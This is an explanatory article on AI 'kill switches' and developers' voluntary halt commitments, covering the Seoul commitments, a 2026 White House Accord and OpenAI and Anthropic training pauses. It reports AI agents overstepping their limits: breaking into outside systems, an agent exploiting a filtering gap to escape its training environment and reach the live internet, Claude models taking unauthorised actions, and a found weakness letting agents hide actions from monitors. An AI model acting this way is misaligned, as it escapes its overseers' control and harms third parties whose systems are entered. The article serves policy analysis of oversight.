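# AI kill switches and promises to halt: whether voluntary commitments by AI developers can be enforced

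## Two meanings of an AI kill switch

An AI kill switch is either a means of stopping a running AI system or an agreement to stop building such systems when danger signs appear. The second meaning reached the news in May 2024, when the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, a two-day meeting of governments and technology companies. On the opening day, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a short text on how they would handle severe risks from their most capable models. They promised, among other things, to abandon a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, called this "a so-called kill switch", and Associated Press reporters wrote in Newsday (2024) that companies facing intolerable risks would have to "hit the kill switch", although nobody at the summit had agreed to build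 a mechanism for shutting down running systems.

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the government's official page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

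The promise to halt is in the fourth of eight numbered paragraphs in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text. The companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigations would hold its risks under the thresholds. The sentence begins with "In the extreme", so halting is a last resort. Mitigations are safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or guarding its weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer has to act.

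Each company sets its own thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It publishes them in a safety framework, which describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish one. OpenAI already had a framework in May 2024, but signatories without one had promised to stop at thresholds they had not yet set. Governments had no shared thresholds either. As the May summit closed, the UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed to start developing them.

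### The switch and the promise

By September 2026 the older, mechanical sense of the phrase was back in the news. In *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Scribner (2026) reported that President Trump had hinted at such technology, saying that we "always have something to stop them". Members of Congress had also introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" about the ability to shut systems down. A few days later, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) reported that the UK government had rejected calls for an AI "kill switch", two years after an earlier UK government co-hosted the signing of a pledge also called a "kill switch".

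"AI kill switch" can refer to a shutdown mechanism or a halt commitment. A shutdown mechanism is the technical and physical means of stopping a system that is already running. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes the factory version as one big switch that turns off every machine in the building. A halt commitment is a developer's stated promise to stop training, using or releasing an AI system under given conditions. It governs what people at a company will do and may not involve any hardware.

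A company can promise to halt without having a shutdown mechanism, as Meta did. In the press release on the Seoul commitments, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, welcomed the pledge and also pointed to Llama 3, which Meta had just launched as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights. Meta could keep its promise by never training a successor, but it still couldn't turn off the copies of Llama 3 on other people's computers. Conversely, a company that runs its model only on its own servers can stop it at any time ("You literally unplug a cable", as Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall), but if the company has promised nothing, no one outside knows when it would.

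A kill switch agreement is an agreement among several developers or governments to halt if they see signs of danger. It need not include any shutdown mechanism. The Seoul text is a loose example, because its 16 identically worded halt commitments have no common trigger. If one company's model crosses that company's threshold, the other fifteen carry on as before.

### Where in a model's life a halt can act

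"Stop" means different things at different stages of a model's development, and a promise that covers one stage may not cover the next.

The earliest point at which a developer can halt is pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. A halt here means that the new model is never created, so there is nothing to steal or misuse. In a recent case, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay on 30 November 2026. The company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards for security and for alignment (getting a model to behave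 as its developers intend), not to any particular incident.

After pretraining, developers refine the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. A halt at this stage leaves a capable model on the company's computers, and its weights still need guarding. In September 2026, OpenAI halted work on existing models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

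A developer can use a model internally before releasing it to customers, including to help design the next model. This stage worries people who fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It is also the hardest stage for outsiders to observe. Anthropic is trying out a narrow halt at this stage, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, its staff will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. They may still use it for security and safety research once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

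Release is the stage the public knows, and a halt there is the easiest for outsiders to notice. But it doesn't prevent the developer from using the model internally. The last possibility is to withdraw the model after release. The developer can cut off customers who reach the model over the internet, but with an open-weight model the developer can do little more than take down its own download page.

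### What a halt commitment has to settle

A developer that promises to stop "if it gets too dangerous" can do almost anything later without breaking that promise. Readers need answers to seven questions to know what a developer has promised.

1. What triggers the halt? It could be a capability that shows up in tests, an estimate of risk, or an event such as a theft of weights. It could also be the behaviour of rivals. A promise that applies only if others halt too, or only if the developer is far enough ahead, is a conditional commitment.
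2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred: the chief executive, the board, an outside body, a public authority?
3. What stops? The answer should name the stage and the models. Anthropic's delay, for example, applies to one pretraining run, while smaller research inside the company goes on.
4. For how long? Anthropic gave a minimum and no maximum.
5. What allows work to resume? A date is one kind of answer and a passed test is another. The two can conflict if the date arrives first.
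6. Who checks? The general word for this is verification, the means by which outsiders establish that a developer or state is doing what it promised. One method is the embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's.
7. What follows a breach? Possible answers run from bad publicity to a fine or a court order.

The Seoul clause requires a company to halt only if the risk reaches the threshold and safeguards cannot bring it back down. The second condition matters more, because crossing the threshold only obliges the company to add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, likewise defines thresholds as points above which additional mitigations become necessary. A company whose engineers expect to fix the problem next month has therefore not yet reached "the extreme", the point at which the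 clause requires a halt.

The text is plain on the second question. Companies are to continue developing and deploying "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", so the companies make the assessment themselves. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and nobody can measure it directly. Each company therefore decides where the thresholds are, whether its model has crossed them, and whether its own safeguards are good enough.

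The signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model that crosses the risk threshold. But a developer mostly learns what a model can do by testing it once it exists, and the signatories promise to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate". In practice, keeping the promise not to develop would usually mean stopping training partway or acting on a forecast. The text doesn't mention use inside the company, which could be read as deployment or not. It also doesn't mention withdrawing a model already on the market, though the provision on continuing to deploy could be read to require this. The text covers only frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory whose model trails the leaders could argue that the promise does not apply to that model, however dangerous it might be.

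The clause contains no time limit. By implication, work may resume once the company judges that risks are back under the threshold. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, read it this way in the UK press release, where he welcomed a promise to halt models "until they can make them safe". The signatories also reserved the right to let their approach to all eight paragraphs "evolve", provided they publish the change and their reasons. This provision was reasonable, since the science of measuring these risks was young in 2024 and thresholds fixed then might have aged badly. But on a plain reading, it also lets a company move a threshold that its model is nearing, or resume halted work by moving one that its model has crossed.

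As for checking, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should share more detail privately with governments or other trusted actors. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders take no part. The text includes nothing on the seventh question, what follows a breach.

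### Voluntary, binding, enforceable

The Seoul text describes its promises as voluntary. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires and that has no stated penalty for breach. A duty is legally binding when failing to perform it is unlawful. It is enforceable when someone also has the standing to act on a breach, the information to discover it, and a remedy that imposes a significant loss on the violator.

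These properties occur separately more often than the debate suggests. A statute can bind a developer to halt but have no practical effect if no inspector can tell whether the computers are still running. A promise that started out as voluntary may also acquire legal force, for instance if the company repeated it in a contract. So the fact that a promise began as voluntary does not settle whether anyone can hold the developer to it. The clearest contrast with a voluntary promise is a shutdown order, a legally binding instruction from a public authority to stop a system or its development.

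OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and would "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. This is progress on one of the seven questions, who checks compliance, but the deadlines do not create a penalty for ignoring the auditor.

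### Four views on who should call a halt

People who take the danger seriously disagree about who should be able to call a halt. One view leaves the decision to each developer, which knows its own models best. The Accord fits this view, with its internal controls and auditors hired by the companies. Another view is that developers and states should agree on common lines and stop at them together. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for a version of this among developers in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, though Diario TI pointed out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* that they named neither a checker nor a consequence for breach. A third view is that governments should hold the power by law. Amodei (2026) takes this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development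 "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants public authorities to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a particular model that poses unacceptable risks. Others think nobody should hold a general switch, because it would not work, because it would do harm, or because the idea misdescribes the problem. Making the last objection, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it was "reductive" to boil so many interconnected technologies down to a single kill switch.

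## The case for leaving the decision to halt with each developer

People who would leave the decision to halt with each developer argue that developers know more about their models and can act faster than a public authority. A developer's own staff run the tests and read the logs, so they see a model misbehave before anybody else can, and they can stop it without asking permission. A public authority would first have to ask for the logs. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detection programs inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word-sized unit in which a model reads and writes) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and expects its staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is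 false. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has a similar tool, which automatically ends a task when the model seems to be trying to escape its test environment.

Supporters of this view must also explain why developers would halt when stopping costs them money. They argue that the market gives developers a reason, because a company that releases a dangerous system loses customers and staff and may end up in court. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, sees no conflict between innovation and trust. "Safety is how trust is earned," he said, as quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

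Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants legislation, so he doesn't hold this view, but he has explained how the market pressure might work. When a recruit accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. Amodei writes that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

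That account comes from an interested party, but an early episode fits it. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training its first Claude model and withheld it for more safety testing. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, but many people in AI safety trusted the company more because of it. Anthropic later pledged not to release models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published similar policies. The episode also shows a limit of the argument, because Amodei had hoped to avoid setting off a race and one began anyway.

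A developer that decides alone also avoids some legal risk. Rivals who agree to pause together may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US statute against agreements that restrain trade. An article in Lawfare points out that a company pausing by itself raises little antitrust concern, because it has made no agreement. Others distrust the officials who might decide instead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it.

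### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has made this view its policy. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) He told reporters the same day that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Earlier that day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development.

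The Accord starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But both companies had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

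Each company is to set up four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine lists as follows:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't.
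3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work, receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of these four controls obliges a company to stop training, using or releasing a model. The closest is the duty to ensure that "any issues" are "remediated", but a company could do this either by halting or by patching the fault while training continues. The controls also set no threshold at which an issue becomes serious enough to require a halt. In this respect the Accord is weaker than the Seoul text, which includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot reduce.

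The Accord therefore does not commit its signatories to halt. People who trust developers to judge each case have no reason to mind, because a company that will stop when it sees danger does not need to say so beforehand. But a signatory could keep training a model that its own auditor considers dangerous without breaking a promise to halt.

Zuckerberg only partly holds the self-policing view. He called the Accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence in what each lab is building, but he also described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. Amodei also called it only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute judged it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. Academics who spoke to the Associated Press disagreed. Shri Narayanan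 of the University of Southern California thought the Accord balanced regulation against room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", given the recent hacking incidents.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody outside the companies has a clear duty to make sure they keep to it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing models, and leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) pointed out that the Accord was a change of direction from June, when the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before their public release.

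On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found that, at the group's launch, nothing the White House had released gave it a part in enforcing the Accord. Clayton has pointed to the model of finance, where regulators worked with the banks they supervised to develop ways of measuring risk. After the group's first meeting, he said in a television interview that it had set out "a protocol and path for making sure those Accords are implemented", as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

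Part of that path became public on 3 December, when the group met the companies and the White House announced dates, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce how it will put its internal controls into effect. The companies are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for the board committees to meet. These dates improve on the September text because outsiders can tell whether a company has named an auditor on time, but none of the milestones concerns halting.

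### What OpenAI and Anthropic halted in 2026

The Accord contains no promise to halt, so the case for leaving the decision to developers depends on what they do unprompted. Two of them did a good deal in 2026.

OpenAI went first, on 18 August. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it secured the computing environments used to train them. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August, and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities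 were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". According to Help Net Security, the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

The next halt followed an incident on 20 September. In a training task, an agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a live public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. Before resuming, it required proof that it had closed the gap and further red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own defences). It also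 permanently stopped training the model involved.

OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after barring internet access during the training of frontier models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which is based on a Reuters text. The Reuters text dates the incident to 2 September. To test its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It announced the resumption on 23 October.

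On 28 September, while that pause was still in effect, OpenAI also halted the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", and that the company had to be able to make "very confident safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

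Axios reported that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By the end of the month, it had disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing some new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old work.

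Neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the pretraining delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, Lotz reported. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect the weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay will continue if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January.

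In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic would hold off on general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Customers who already have access to earlier models will keep it.

The last of Anthropic's measures, the 14-day wait, is a standing rule for every new model that advances the frontier. Amodei compares a waiting period to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. If each model can start work on its successor as soon as its training ends, the cycle can become too fast for people to study what they have built. Two weeks gives staff some time to examine the new model before it influences the next one. The wait ends after 14 days regardless of what they have found. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

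| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in; signs of "Critical" cyber capability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks; largest planned run until 28 August | Secured environments; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet from a closed training environment | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Over by 1 October, 11 days after the incident | Gap closed and further red-teaming done |
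| OpenAI, 28 September | Safety concerns | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | No specific test; Altman spoke generally of "very confident safety cases" |
| Anthropic, disclosed by end of August | Claude's unauthorised actions in tests | Some training; some new product features | Several weeks | For reassigned teams, set security criteria |
| Anthropic, pretraining | None; a precaution | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, November to January | The company's satisfaction with its security and alignment work |
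| Anthropic, releases | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better detection |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | End of training of a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days for each model | The date |

This record is better than a cynic would have predicted. Both companies stopped valuable work, and only OpenAI, in its August pause, gave a threshold in a safety framework as a reason. A developer that halted only when a written rule required it might have kept training through the September incident. The companies' own judgment led to more of these pauses than their promises did, as supporters of self-policing would expect.

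The halts were also narrow. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the August hold, and Anthropic is continuing smaller research during the pretraining delay. Axios wrote of the two companies in September that "neither is stopping." Safety experts told Fortune that they welcomed the pauses but said more was needed.

### What the insiders missed

Developers are the first to see most dangers, but not some important ones. After the September incident, OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent did reach the internet, so at least the first assumption was false.

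Outsiders have also found dangers that the company's own staff had not. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Through one of them, agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, which can pause a task within the hour but only in response to actions it detects. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

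Someone inside the company can also see the danger and fail to persuade the person who decides. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, people at the company already knew of the danger. This seems to me the more serious problem for the self-policing view, since better tests would not solve it. A rule that leaves the decision with the developer gives it to the executive responsible for the release date, not to the engineer who reads the logs.

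### Whether outsiders could confirm a halt

The public has little beyond Anthropic's word for the pretraining delay. A software developer hostile to the company asks on the blog Tech Trenches how anyone outside would know that the pause had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The blogger makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait. Anthropic decides which research falls under the exemption for safety and security work. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what qualifies, but he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of which jobs used the new model.

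Anthropic's prospectus gives one good reason to believe the company about the delay. The company had to file this description of its business and risks for potential investors before it listed on the stock market, and it became public on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus said that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something.

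The prospectus contains evidence of a delay of roughly the length Amodei later announced. It doesn't show how firm the November plan had been, or whether the company would have been ready to start then. A developer can describe an ordinary delay as caution, and only people with access to its internal schedule could tell the difference.

### Customers, investors and rivals

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is consistent with Huang's remark, since the company put safety ahead of speed and investors paid more for its shares, but it may have had other causes. The index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. The company's value had also fallen from $2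 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, to around $1.3 trillion, and a price can rebound for many reasons after such a large, fast drop. The rise is evidence, at most, that investors did not punish the delay. Investors who had read the prospectus had also known about the delay since October.

In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. Amodei calls the delays "costly", and he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. So Anthropic expects to lose money by halting, at least in the short run, and hopes to earn it back through reputation. OpenAI seems to have some doubts about how patient shareholders would be. Altman said in September that the company would put off its own listing until it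 could "make confident safety decisions".

Reputation also restrains developers only when customers notice a harm and care about it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered may never have bought anything from OpenAI, so it has no business to take elsewhere. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that race dynamics push developers into unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". Economists call such costs externalities, and they are the standard reason to expect a market to supply too little of something, in this case caution. Legal liability could make developers pay for some of the harm, but the argument would then depend partly on the courts as well as on the developer's judgement.

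Rivals are a harder problem, because no developer can stop another. While Anthropic was holding back its next pretraining run, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to slow.

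Anthropic had not stopped competing either. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data that autumn, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate came too early to reflect the pretraining delay, but it suggests that the earlier halts had not slowed the company much.

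Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also limits how long one company can halt alone. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks and all of it in three months. Amodei himself says the Race to the Top works less well for a company that is not leading, so a long halt would weaken the influence that was supposed to make the halt worthwhile. A developer could accept that loss, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Without that belief, a company acting alone has time to fix a known fault or guard its weights better, but probably not to wait a year for the science of alignment to catch up.

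Neither company that halted in 2026 thinks this arrangement is enough. In June OpenAI said that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amodei wrote in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

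## The case for developers and states agreeing to halt together

A developer that halts alone falls behind its rivals, so each may be willing to halt only if the others do. A kill switch agreement would let them all stop at once, so that none falls behind. Executives at the leading American companies now make this argument. In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might adjust its pace, possibly together with other developers, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). He hoped that other companies would slow down too, but acknowledged that some might not agree. In 2023 he had dismissed a public call for a six-month pause. NDTV Profit reported that in their memo of 30 November, he and Brockman complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

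In July, 1,178 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies had asked for something similar in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Inc. Russia. They wanted the US government to support international work on mechanisms that could slow frontier AI if that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter, which did not commit anyone to halt.

In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it allowed "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment, as quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

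Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if the others did not. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. The evaluators come first because a developer that can see its rivals keeping to a limit has less reason to break it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of the plan by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists what Amodei thought developers might limit: the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

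Neither Amodei nor Altman is asking for a general halt. Altman uses "pacing" to mean progress that is rapid but slower than it could be. A limit on pace can still require a halt, because a developer that reaches the limit early has to wait.

### Conditional promises and coordinated pausing

OpenAI's Charter, which sets out its mission, already contains an unusual conditional commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

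Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that OpenAI's Charter has no criteria for which projects qualify or how close to building AGI a project must be. OpenAI would judge both. The clause also covers only a race in which a rival is clearly ahead and clearly careful. It is of little use when two companies are level and each believes it is the careful one.

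In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed something closer to a full agreement in a paper called *Coordinated pausing*. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
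3. The other developers learn of the failure. They stop developing and deploying similar models too, and also hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only if certain safety thresholds have been reached.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company whose model crosses its threshold stops while the others carry on. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, when one company's model fails a test, every company working on a similar model stops. A company then has less to lose by reporting a failed test, because it doesn't fall behind its rivals.

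The word "similar" is a weakness in the scheme, because a company with a smaller model, or one of a different design, could argue that a rival's failure isn't relevant to its own work. A company that runs its own tests also still has a reason to choose easy ones, because it loses months of work if it fails, even though its rivals lose the same months.

### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 replaces the failed test with a measurement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the idea on 22 November, and Altman and Brockman adopted it in their memo eight days later. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit to their models' capabilities and to stop there until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that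 he considers this urgent because AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

The main measurement would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity suits a halt commitment because a developer can track it during pretraining and stop a run before the model is finished, whereas coordinated pausing begins only after a model fails a test.

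Pachocki accepts that developers calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't measure the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, as Diario TI noted. A developer could therefore stop pretraining at the agreed limit and still make its model more capable by other means. For this reason, OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. It has promised to publish its own perplexity figures over time, but outsiders cannot check the internal code that produces them.

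The memo includes a duty to halt, which most proposals of 2026 lack. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, so nobody has to stop until developers agree on a number.

### When it pays to keep the promise

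Game theory can show when a developer would keep such a promise without a court to enforce it. In a simple model, two developers choose in each period, such as a month, whether to halt or race. If both halt, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If one races while the other halts, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are made up, and their order is what matters.

In a single period, each developer does better by racing: it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other halts, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they halted together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the usual reason people think slowdown agreements must fail.

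The result changes when developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each developer promises to halt for as long as the other halts, and to race forever once it detects a breach. Let w be the weight a developer puts on the next period compared with the present one. If w is 0.9, a payoff next month counts for nine-tenths of the same payoff today. The weight is low when a developer is impatient or thinks the contest may be over by next month.

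A developer that keeps its promise gets 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − w) in total. One that breaks it gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Halting is at least as good when

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

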